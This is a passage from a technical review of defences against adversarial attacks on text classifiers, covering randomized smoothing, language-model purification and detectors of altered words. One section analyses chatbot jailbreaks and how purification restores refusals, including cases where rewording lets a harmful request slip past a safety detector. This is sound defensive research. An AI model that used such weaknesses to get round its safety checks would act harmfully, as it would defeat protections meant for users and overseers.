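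Chen and colleagues say the gap arises because noise in a longer request is more likely to remove information needed to recognise the harmful intent. Their own formula doesn't support this, because the chance β^K of hiding all the critical tokens falls with every repetition. A simpler explanation may be that the masking formula limits the number of changes, however long the text is. At their threshold, the limit is four changes with β = 0.1 and seven with β = 0.25, and the measured averages level off just below those limits. A defender could raise the limit by adding more noise, but only if the text has enough redundancy to withstand it, and ordinary long texts seldom repeat their whole message five times.

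In a different test, Chen and colleagues let the attacker change only the later part of a prompt. They left the first ten tokens alone, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. The average radius with masking then rose with the noise, from 3.87 at β = 0.1 to 6.57 at 0.25 and 12.35 at 0.5. At β = 1 it was infinite, because the noise erased everything the attacker could change.

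An infinite radius isn't desirable here, though. Someone could add "do not answer this" to a harmful request, and a reader might reasonably judge the result harmless, but the addition would never reach the detector. The test also relies on the defender knowing that the opening is intact. For ordinary text, Chen and colleagues suggest noise that depends on each token's importance, but they consider proving tight guarantees for it efficiently to be an open problem.

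### RanMASK: hiding most of a news item

Zeng and colleagues show how much the tolerable level of noise depends on the task. Their method, RanMASK, hides a fixed percentage of the words, classifies many masked copies, and takes a majority vote. They train the classifier on masked texts, so RanMASK isn't strictly purification. The classifier is a BERT-family model, already pretrained to fill in blanks, so the method has no separate step for rebuilding the text.

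Because the number of hidden words is fixed, the guarantee takes a slightly different form. If a text has h words and m of them stay visible, the chance that at least one of d altered words is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, m) / C(h, m).

Altering d words can lower the vote share for the right category by at most λΔ. Here Δ is the share of masked copies in which at least one of the d positions is visible, and λ is the share of correct answers on those copies when they are made from the original text. If five words are altered in a 43-word news item and each copy leaves four words visible, Δ is 0.40, so the other 60% of copies contain none of the altered words.

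Zeng and colleagues report the number of altered words that RanMASK can withstand on at least half of the test texts. Wang and colleagues tested PURE on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

| Words hidden | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: words certified | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
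| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | not reported | not reported |

The classifier still recognised the topic of 91.1% of news items when nine words in ten were hidden, but it did no better than chance at classifying sentiment on SST-2. Nearly any handful of words from a sports report suggests sport, but the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one word, such as "love", which heavy masking usually hides.

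The word "certified" is slightly too strong for these figures. Zeng and colleagues estimate λ by averaging over randomly chosen positions, and find that it is close to the overall share of correct answers. But an attacker can choose to alter the most informative words, and λ may be higher than average for those, since the classifier does best on copies of the original that show them. To guarantee robustness against every possible choice, they would have to set λ to 1, which would raise the share of correct votes needed in the example above from 84% to 90%.

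Real attacks often change more than five words. TextFooler altered about 9 of 43 words in news items, so many of its attacks lie outside the guarantee. RanMASK still raised accuracy on AG News when it hid 90% of the words, from 15.8% to 55.1% under TextFooler, from 26.7% to 41.1% under BERT-Attack, and from 33.0% to 57.5% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

Part of this improvement comes from the voting. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.7%. They note that vote counts can mislead attacks that use the scores to guide a greedy search, so the higher accuracy with voting may partly reflect a weakened attack.

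On SST-2, the method could mask only 30% of the words without losing much clean accuracy, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.4% to just 12.9%. A second version used a language model to estimate each word's probability in context and masked less probable words more often. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4% and under DeepWordBug from 27.5% to 41.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. Noise that depends on the word can evidently work better than uniform noise, but the proof doesn't cover this version because it assumes that every word is equally likely to be masked.

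### Synonyms as noise

Another way to preserve the meaning is to replace words only with similar ones. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a set of up to 100 related words and replaces it with a random member of that set, which may be the word itself. It then classifies many such copies of the sentence and returns the most common label.

The guarantee depends on how much the sets overlap. If the attacker replaces x with x′, the noise draws from Pₓ′ instead of Pₓ. The share of words common to both sets has the same role as β in masking, but it can be much larger. Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms, from a word to its synonyms, then to their synonyms, and so on. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, all of its words get the same set. The sets then overlap completely, so the noise removes all information about which of these words the attacker chose,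 while the replacement stays fairly close in meaning.

Overlap has to be very high because Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word at once. They take each word's overlap with its least favourable synonym, multiply these overlaps across the text, and subtract the product from 1 to get the possible loss. The answer is certain to hold if the leading category's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice that loss. For a review of 215 words, this guarantee requires an average overlap of at least about 99.7%, even if the classifier is right on every noised copy.

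On IMDb, a BERT classifier with this defence reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%, the share of reviews it classified correctly and for which no permitted combination of synonyms could change the result. Without the defence, BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network with the defence reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for an older method.

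The size of the synonym sets has the same kind of effect as β. Ye and colleagues varied it for the smaller network on IMDb:

| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger synonym sets overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy. But they also contain less closely related words, and eventually both accuracies fall. With sets of up to 100 words, the classifier loses almost no clean accuracy, so this noise comes closest to doing what Gaussian noise does for images, which is to cover the attacker's possible changes while leaving most of the content recognisable.

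The guarantee covers only changes that the defender has foreseen, which are replacements from a fixed table of words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy under TextFooler must also be at least 87.35%, but this holds only if TextFooler picks its words from the same table. Misspellings and BERT-Attack's candidates don't come from any such table. Like Li, Song and Qiu, Zeng and colleagues object to defences of this kind, and they designed RanMASK to work without a list of synonyms.

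*Text-CRS* (2023) criticises a different assumption, that all synonyms of a word should be equally likely replacements. "Excellent" and "admirable" are both synonyms of "good", but not equally close to it. Its noise makes closer synonyms more likely. This may preserve the meaning better, but the defender still has to know which synonyms an attacker might use.

### Insertions and deletions

The guarantees so far compare texts position by position, which works only if the attacker leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Inserting a single token at the start shifts every later token by one place, so nearly every position may hold a different token. Swapping one word for another can also shift the later tokens, since "police" may be one token and "gendarmerie" several. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover insertions or deletions.

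*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence with probability p_del and closes the gaps. It measures an attack by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original sequence into the attacked one.

Random deletion can undo an attacker's insertions. If the noise deletes each token independently with probability p_del, it removes all d inserted tokens with probability p_del^d, leaving a noised copy of the original text with no trace of the insertions. The model therefore gives the right answer with probability at least p_del^d · p_A, where p_A is its probability of doing so on noised copies of the original. Masking can't provide this guarantee because it would leave d extra blanks.

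For any mixture of the three kinds of edit, the certified radius is the largest whole number d that satisfies

d ≤ log(1 − p_A + τ) / log p_del.

This is the masking formula with p_del in place of β. At the same p_A, deletion noise therefore guarantees robustness to as many changes as masking does, and the changes may include insertions and deletions. The noise only has to give similar results for inputs a few edits apart, and Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that it must imitate the attack. The guarantee can therefore cover misspellings that split a word into more tokens, though each counts as several edits.

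The drawback of deletion noise for sentences is that it leaves no blanks to mark where words are missing, either for a reader or for a model rebuilding the text. Huang and colleagues tested it on computer programs instead, training a detector called MalConv to recognise malicious software from the bytes of files with random deletions. Using about a thousand noised copies per file, it reached a certified accuracy of 91% against attacks of up to 128 byte edits. Checking every possible attack of that size would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the detector.

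A radius of 128 is far larger than any reported for sentences, largely because sentences are much shorter than files. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46% for 128 edits. At that rate, a file of a million bytes would still keep about 5,400 of them, while the 17-word Wiltshire item would lose every word in 91% of copies.

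## Rebuilding the noised text with a language model

RanMASK handles missing words by training its classifier on text with blanks. A purifier instead fills in the blanks before classification, so the classifier receives complete sentences and can, at least in principle, remain unchanged. Li and colleagues built the first purifier of this kind for text, using BERT to fill in the blanks.

### Ten repairs and an average

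Their method treats every input the same way, whether or not anyone has attacked it:

1. It makes ten copies of the text and damages each one at random, by blanking out some tokens and inserting extra blanks between others.
2. BERT fills in all the blanks, which gives ten slightly different complete texts.
3. The classifier scores each of them, and the average of the ten scores decides the category.

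Li and colleagues considered the long chain of small steps in image purifiers too slow and replaced it with independent repetitions.

A single BERT model does both the filling and the classifying. If X is a clean training text, X′ the same text with blanks and y the correct category, training minimises

L(C(X), y) + L(C(X′), y) + L(F(X′), X),

where C is the model's classification, F is its attempt to fill the blanks, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. The first two terms teach the model to classify texts with and without blanks, and the third teaches it to restore missing words. The main version also uses adversarial training. It shifts the embeddings of X′ slightly in the direction that increases the error, and the model learns to recover X from the shifted version too.

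Li and colleagues ran the attacks against the complete system, so the attacker saw the averaged scores. These are the accuracies with and without the defence:

| Attack | Candidates per word | IMDb, undefended | IMDb, purified | AG News, undefended | AG News, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| TextFooler | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
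| BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

Purification reduces performance on clean text only slightly and helps against every attack tested, but it helps less when the attacker has more replacement words to choose from. Li and colleagues argue that long lists of candidate replacements seriously damage the meaning of the text, and they recommend tighter limits for future attacks, but a real attacker could ignore those limits.

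The purifier defends against TextFooler better than adversarial training on TextFooler's own output does. When Li and colleagues added TextFooler's output to the training data, accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler with 50 candidates rose from 2% to 18%. The purifier reached 51% without access to the attacker's candidates.

### Whether longer texts explain the better results on reviews

Against TextFooler, purification gained 61 and 48 points on the reviews but only 29 and 16 on the news items. The reviews average 220 words and the news items 40. Li and colleagues did not test whether length causes the difference.

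A longer text should be easier to repair because altered words make up a smaller share of it. In the original tests of TextFooler, the attack changed about 6% of the words in reviews and 22% in the shorter news items. At those rates, the ten words nearest to a blank would include on average 0.6 altered words in a review and 2.2 in a news item. A review also has more words that reveal its category, so the category can still be recognizable after the noise removes several of them.

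But the review and news tests differed in more than length. Li and colleagues required altered reviews to stay closer to the original, with a sentence similarity of at least 0.7 compared with 0.5 for news, which made reviews harder to attack. The news classifier also chooses between four categories instead of two, so an attacker can succeed with any of three wrong answers. And DiffuseDef, which cleans hidden states instead of words, did about equally well on both. Length may help a purifier that refills blanks, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

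### What the repetitions contribute

Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system against TextFooler attacks with 12 candidates, using 100 film reviews. The undefended classifier got 10% of the attacked reviews right.

| Filler and classifier | One refill, no inserted blanks | One refill, with inserted blanks | Ten refills, with inserted blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 11% | 20% | 72% |
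| One jointly trained model | 29% | 45% | 76% |
| Jointly trained, with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 86% |

When the language model and classifier are trained separately, filling the blanks once barely helps, but averaging ten attempts brings accuracy to 72%. Joint training adds only four percentage points, and adversarial training adds another ten. A defender could therefore keep most of the benefit without changing the classifier.

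Averaging probably helps partly by evening out bad refills. A single refill with inserted blanks lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 94% to 87%. Averaging may also make an attack less likely to succeed by luck. An attack tries hundreds of versions of a text, and the system refills each one differently. If one refill in 100 misleads the classifier, an attacker who makes 200 tries has an 87% chance of getting at least one misleading refill.

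More than ten repetitions brought no further improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that averaging over more repetitions makes the scores smoother, which lets the attacker see small differences between candidate words.

### MaskPure: a separate filler and a vote

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, returned to separate models for filling in words and classifying text. Their purifier makes 11 copies of the input, masks 30% of the words in each, and fills the gaps with a BERT model tuned on text from the same dataset. It passes the results to an existing classifier, without adversarial training. They reasoned that one model trained for both jobs may do each less well, and that the model filling the gaps should be tuned on the kind of text it has to restore.

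They compared three ways of combining the 11 answers. Suppose eight copies point to science and three to world news. The defence can average the classifier's scores for the copies, or report the shares of the vote (73% and 27%), or report only the winner, as 100% science. The choice made a large difference to accuracy after attack:

| Answers combined by | AG News, TextFooler (12) | AG News, TextFooler (50) | AG News, DeepWordBug | IMDb, TextFooler (12) | IMDb, DeepWordBug |
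|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| Average score | 63.9% | 53.5% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Vote shares | 76.3% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Winner only | 85.8% | 84.0% | 87.8% | 82.0% | 78.0% |

All three versions use the same masking rate, filler and classifier, so better repairs can hardly explain the 22-point gap between the average and the winner-only version on AG News. As with RanMASK's votes, the gain probably comes from misleading attacks that rely on the scores. If the defence reports only a winner, the scores stay at 100% and 0% until the answer flips, which gives the attacker almost no guidance. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads such attacks, and they call for attacks that can handle it.

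The averaged scores are therefore the fairest comparison with Li and colleagues. On reviews, MaskPure's 73.0% is almost the same as the 72% Li and colleagues got with separate models, and below the 81.5% of their main version. The 73.0% and 72% each come from samples of 100 reviews. On news items, MaskPure is slightly ahead with 12 candidates (63.9% against 61.5%) and well ahead with 50 (53.5% against 34.9%). A filler tuned on news may explain this, but the two tests also used different classifiers. There is little sign that joint training does harm. It helped slightly in the test by Li and colleagues, but their separate filler was an ordinary BERT not tuned on reviews.

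MaskPure's results also weaken the case for text length as an explanation, because in the winner-only version it did slightly better on the short news items than on the reviews.

Gietz and Kalita believe that MaskPure was the first purifier of this kind to succeed against misspellings. With averaged scores, it raised accuracy on news under DeepWordBug from 37.1% to 68.9%. RanMASK's guarantee also applies to MaskPure, but at a masking rate of 30% it typically covers only one altered word per news item.

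### Adding blanks without removing anything

If filling blanks once does so little, the filling may not be essential. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *[MASK] Insertion for anti-adversarial attacks*, leave out this step. Their method, MI4D, adds blanks to the start of the text, numbering 30% of its tokens. A 40-token news item gets 12 blanks and keeps all its original tokens. The classifier receives texts with these blanks both in training and in use. Because MI4D changes the classifier's training, it is not purification in the strict sense.

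Hu and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and averaged the results of five training runs:

| Test data | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.4% → 36.4% | 6.2% → 34.5% | 17.0% → 45.6% | 29.7% → 58.3% |
| AG News | 15.8% → 66.7% | 26.7% → 69.7% | 33.0% → 62.4% | 49.2% → 73.9% |
| IMDb | 0.5% → 56.2% | 0.6% → 54.2% | 48.5% → 93.6% | 11.9% → 69.8% |

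MI4D classifies each text once instead of ten or eleven times, and clean accuracy stays the same or rises. The method places the blanks by a fixed rule, so a text gets the same answer every time. Its gains therefore can't come from confusing the attacker with random scores, though that could explain the gains of methods that mask at random.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. In each layer of a model like BERT, a token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, so it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They assume that the chance of a successful defence equals the share of the clean text's hull that the attacked text's hull covers. Removing tokens can shrink a hull but not enlarge it, so they conclude that inserting blanks must work at least as well as RanMASK's masking.

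The proof depends on that assumption, which implausibly implies that deleting exactly the words the attacker put in could never help, because doing so would also shrink the hull. The empirical comparison with RanMASK is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues measured 25.0% for RanMASK on AG News under TextFooler, far below the 68.6% that Gietz and Kalita list.

### Why refilling keeps the attacker's words

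Chen and colleagues describe purification with Bayes' rule, which shows why blank-filling leaves so much of an attack in place. Let z be the noised text and x₀ a possible original. An ideal purifier would choose among originals according to

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(x₀) · p(z | x₀).

The first factor is how probable x₀ is as ordinary language, and the second is the probability that the noise would turn x₀ into z. Real purifiers only approximate this, and Chen and colleagues warn that the repaired text may not be more probable than the input.

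Masking noise turns words into blanks but never into other words. If z contains "gendarmerie", then p(z | x₀) is zero for every original that has "police" in that position. The ideal purifier therefore always keeps every visible word, however odd it looks. The first factor affects only the blanks, where it favours words that suit the visible ones, including those the attacker put in. If the noise hides "battalion" in "deception battalion massa", the model fills the blank based on "deception" and "massa", and it probably won't rank "squad" first.

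Most altered words stay visible after masking. Masking 30% of the words in a news item with nine altered words hides only two or three of those nine on average. Repeating the masking on 11 copies doesn't solve this, because each altered word has a 92% chance of staying visible in most of them.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a favourable review begins by crediting its author with the common sense to know that oil cannot last forever. TextFooler fooled the undefended classifier by changing a few words, such as "have" to "possess". Against the purifier, it changed many more words, producing "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", and still failed to fool the classifier.

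Li and colleagues show four of the refilled versions. All four keep "knows" and "oils", as well as "amateur", which had replaced "avid". Only one restores "common sense" and "last forever". The refills also add errors, such as "power skateboards" for "powerboards". The classifier's confidence that the review was favourable was 80.1% for the attacked text and between 76.2% and 81.4% for the four refilled versions. The refills evidently did little to restore this review, and the defence worked because the jointly trained classifier could classify the damaged text correctly.

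Adversarial training may make the language model depend less on the visible words when it fills in the masked ones. The model learns to recover the original text from slightly distorted embeddings, so its input during training is not entirely reliable. But these distortions shift every vector slightly, whereas an attacker replaces a few words completely.

### A denoiser that has to judge every word

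Under uniform replacement noise, any word may be wrong, so the denoiser has to weigh each one against its context.

In discrete diffusion models, which remove noise from tokens step by step, the difference appears in the formula for the reverse process. Chen and colleagues give the rate at which this process changes a text x into a text y that differs in one token:

rate(x → y) = p_t(y)/p_t(x) × forward rate(y → x).

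The ratio compares how probable the two texts are at the current noise level, and a neural network estimates it. The forward rate is how fast the noise changes y back into x. Under masking, the forward process only turns words into blanks, so the reverse process only fills blanks and never changes a position it has filled. Under uniform replacement, both processes can turn any word into any other, so the model can correct an altered word, or one of its own earlier mistakes, at any later step.

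This ability to self-correct may be one reason why uniform diffusion did better than masked diffusion in the comparison by Davis and colleagues. But they measured the quality of generated programs, and a model that corrects its own mistakes may not undo changes made by an attacker.

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious a denoiser for replacement noise should be. Suppose it knows the rest of the text, and that a visible token has probability p of appearing in that context in ordinary language. The odds that this token is the original are

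p/(1 − p) × (1 − β)(|V| − 1)/β,

where β is again the probability of replacement and |V| the size of the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and β = 0.25, the second factor is about 150,000, because random replacement very rarely produces any particular word. The chance that an ideal denoiser keeps the token is then:

| Probability of the token in its context | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | Masking, any β, if visible |
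|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 83% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13% | 5% | 0.6% | 100% |

A denoiser for replacement noise can remove a visible word that makes no sense, such as "massa" after "deception battalion". It would almost never remove a plausible one, such as "plot" in place of "story", at any of these noise levels, because wrong words in the noise model are drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, while an attacker picks words that fit the context.

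Heavier noise makes the denoiser more likely to replace improbable tokens, but the figures for β = 0.9 are too optimistic because they assume that the rest of the text is known. With nine tokens in ten replaced, the denoiser would have hardly any context for judging the remaining one. The denoiser also wrongly replaces some words in clean text, because names, technical terms and unusual phrases can be as improbable as an attacker's words, and it cannot tell them apart.

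### DiffTextPure

Chen and colleagues built a purifier, DiffTextPure, that works with either kind of noise. It masks or replaces each token with probability β, rebuilds the text, and passes the result to a chatbot or a safety detector, which needs no retraining. The rebuilding model can be a discrete diffusion model or a large language model instructed to do so. In the attack tests, they used a discrete diffusion model and set β to 0.25.

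These tests concern jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. Many contain an added string of near-gibberish, which makes them well suited to purification. The string is improbable as language, so the model is unlikely to restore it exactly after noise has damaged it. The request is ordinary language and often survives. In an example from Chen and colleagues, purification changed the string but preserved the request for a death threat word for word, and the chatbot refused.

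The purifier can also change the request. In another example, it changed a question about how to "hack into" a corporate network to one about how to "log into" it, and the chatbot answered the harmless question. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the purifier's training data, which seldom contain harmful requests. In terms of Bayes' rule, once the noise has corrupted "hack", the purifier chooses a replacement mainly by how common it is, and people write about logging into networks far more often than about hacking into them.

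Chen and colleagues measured how often three chatbots refused 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. In the first two rows for each chatbot, the attacker prepared the inputs against the undefended chatbot. In the third row, the attacker attacked the whole defended system.

| Chatbot | Attack | No defence | Replacement noise | Masking noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Five jailbreaks (range) | 0–4% | 90–98% | 86–98% |
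| Vicuna-7B | In-context attack | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | Attack on the whole system | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | Five jailbreaks (range) | 0–80% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | In-context attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Attack on the whole system | 0% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | Five jailbreaks (range) | 0–84% | 94–100% | 96–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | In-context attack | 86% | 73% | 69% |
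| Llama-3-8B | Attack on the whole system | 0% | 82% | 80% |

DiffTextPure restored nearly all the refusals against most jailbreaks. The two kinds of noise did about equally well, since a two-point difference across 50 requests is a single request. Chen and colleagues are cautious about the high figures for attacks on the whole system, because randomness makes weaknesses harder for an attacker to find but doesn't remove them.

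The purifier made Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B refuse less often under the in-context attack, which relies on the text around a request instead of an added string. Vicuna-7B refused 33 of the 50 requests without a defence, 15 with masking and 8 with replacement noise. The 73% and 69% reported for Llama-3-8B can't be exact, since neither is a possible share of 50 requests. Llama-2-7B refused every request in all three conditions.

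Part of the drop may come from how Chen and colleagues count refusals. Their program looks for a fixed list of refusal phrases and does not judge whether an answer is harmful. If the purifier turns "hack into" into "log into" and the chatbot explains how to log in, the program counts a successful attack even though the answer is harmless. A more worrying possibility is that the surrounding text reads like ordinary language, so the purifier restores it along with its effect, while the noise removes some of the words that would have prompted a refusal. The refusal counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

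Whether a harmless rewording is a success also depends on which system receives it. If a chatbot receives only the "log into" version, its answer will be harmless. But a safety detector given that version will probably label the request safe, and if the original wording is then forwarded to a chatbot, the harmful request gets through.

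## Finding the altered words or characters and repairing only those

DiffTextPure corrupted "hack" because random noise is equally likely to change every word. A defender can instead estimate the probability that an attacker altered each word or character, and repair only the suspicious ones.

Take the Wiltshire item again, in which the attacker altered four words and any one of three others reveals the topic. Suppose that a detector flags each altered word with probability r and, by mistake, each unaltered word with probability f. If these events are independent, the chance that it flags all four altered words and spares at least one telling word is

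r⁴ × (1 − f³).

Random masking is the special case in which r and f both equal β, and it reaches at most 20%. A detector with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 reaches 66%. On average, the detector flags fewer than one of the 13 unaltered words, while random masking at the best β hides nearly 11.

If the detector misses more of the altered words, so that r = 0.55, the 66% falls to 9%. Each missed word can also cause errors when the model repairs its neighbours. False alarms put correct words at risk of being changed, even in texts that nobody has attacked. At f = 0.05, the detector would flag about 11 words in a clean 220-word review.

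A defender who adds noise to a text knows exactly how probable each corrupted version is. When the defender only repairs altered words or characters, the attacker's changes are the only corruption. The factor p(z | x₀) in Bayes' rule is then the probability that an attacker would turn the original text x₀ into the received text z, and the defender has to guess it. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about the attacker, for instance that altered words are misspelled or rare.

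### Recognising misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a model that recognises misspelled words in front of an unchanged classifier. Their attacker may make only one or two letter edits in a film-review sentence and may not change the first or last letter of a word. One edit still cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Human readers found that 48 of 50 attacked reviews that had fooled the classifier kept their sentiment, so there is much less doubt about what to restore than with word swaps.

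The recogniser is a small recurrent network. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. It reads the whole sentence in this form and predicts the intended word at each position, choosing from 10,000 words. The researchers trained it on reviews they had corrupted with the same four kinds of edit the attacker uses: swapping neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

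Rare words and names are often outside the network's 10,000-word vocabulary, so the network marks them as unknown. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks: keeping the word as written, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second recogniser with a 78,000-word vocabulary.

| Defence for BERT | Words wrong, per 100 | Sensitivity | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
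| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 11.2 | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, keep unknown words | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, replace with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The fallback that got the most words right was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the recogniser by corrupting one word in every permitted way. If the recogniser keeps unknown words, each new misspelling gives the classifier a new input, and one of them may fool it. Replacing every unknown word with "a" turns most of those misspellings into the same sentence.

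Substituting a neutral word for unknown words also replaces correctly spelled names, which lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on a sample of 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase task. Keeping the unknown words did not lower clean accuracy and protected about as well. After one edit, accuracy was 84.5% with unknown words kept and 82.5% with the neutral word; after two, it was 81.5% and 82.5%.

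The defence also weakens when the attacker makes more edits. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested the "a" version against an attacker who could put one typo in every word. Its accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 89.6% to 53.2%, and its average over six language tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. The recogniser had already seen these kinds of misspelling in training.

### One code for similar spellings

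Some typos have no certain correction. "Aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. Jones and colleagues avoid having to choose, by giving words that are easy to confuse a common code:

1. They take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that share a possible typo.
2. They group linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
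3. They replace every word of an input with its code. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that matches nothing becomes a blank.
4. They fine-tune BERT on text in this form, so the classifier does change.

Putting every chain of linked words into one cluster gives the most protection, because all permitted typos of a word then map to the same code. But it also merges words such as "at" and "about", which share no typo and are linked only through other words. A second version therefore balances mapping each word's typos to few codes against giving frequent words separate codes.

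The short sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings, and a typical film-review sentence has about 10⁹⁷. With the balanced codes, all the permitted misspellings of a sentence map to a single coded sentence for 66% of SST-2 sentences. Most of the other SST-2 sentences have only a few possible coded versions, so Jones and colleagues could check every one. Average accuracy over the six tasks with these codes was 76.1% on clean text and 71.3% against the worst permitted misspelling. Ordinary BERT scored 86.2% on clean text and 6.6% under a limited search for damaging typos.

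The codes work much like SAFER's overlapping synonym sets but need no randomness. They erase most of the information about which spelling the attacker chose, but they cover only the changes the defender has foreseen. A word with two typos often becomes a blank, and a correctly spelled "gendarmerie" counts as an ordinary word. The codes also reduce accuracy on clean text, by an amount that varies with the task. BERT lost 3.9 points on MRPC and 15.5 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

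### DISP: a detector for altered words

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, a defence against both misspellings and word swaps. Like the word recogniser, DISP cleans the text before it reaches an unchanged classifier. Both therefore fit the definition of purification, although they appeared three years before the method that Li and colleagues considered the first for text.

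DISP uses two BERT models. The first is trained on examples of known attacks to label each token as altered or unaltered. DISP blanks out each flagged token, and the second model predicts an embedding for the missing word from the two tokens on each side. DISP then inserts the word whose embedding is nearest to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues assume that a word of similar meaning is good enough, so the second model does not have to recover the exact original.

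To generate attacks, they tried 50 random changes per text and kept one that altered the classifier's answer if they found any. The results on SST-2, where BERT scores 92.3% on clean sentences with or without DISP, were as follows:

| Change | Altered tokens found | Flags that were correct | BERT alone | With DISP | DISP, true words filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 89% | 97% | 65.0% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
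| Random word | 65% | 84% | 53.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Word with a nearby embedding | 55% | 48% | 65.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues replaced every flagged token with the true original. When the attack substituted words with nearby embeddings, this added only 1.4 points, leaving accuracy 13 points below the clean level. DISP's main weakness against plausible word swaps is therefore failing to detect them.

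Repair matters more for misspellings, because blanking a misspelled word removes the letters that show what it was. DISP changed "disapponitment" to "that", and the classifier then labelled a negative review positive. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", DISP replaced "funtny" with "silly" and "gbad" with "one", and the classifier labelled a positive review negative.

Running an ordinary spelling corrector before DISP raised average accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0%. On the longer IMDb reviews, the same combination lowered it from 93.1% to 90.9%. The corrector found 94% of the words with an inserted letter in those reviews, but it also flagged about 22 unaltered words for every altered one.

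DISP trained on IMDb did almost as well on SST-2 as DISP trained on SST-2 itself (80.1% against 80.8%), but the kinds of attack stayed the same. *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023) later tested DISP on SST-2 against TextFooler, which searches for damaging words much more systematically than those attacks. DISP raised accuracy only from 16.2% to 37.2%.

### Rarity as a warning sign

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) replaced the trained detector with a simple rule, based on the observation that attacks tend to swap common words for rare ones. In IMDb reviews, the typical substitute from the PWWS attack was about 12 times rarer in the training data than the word it replaced.

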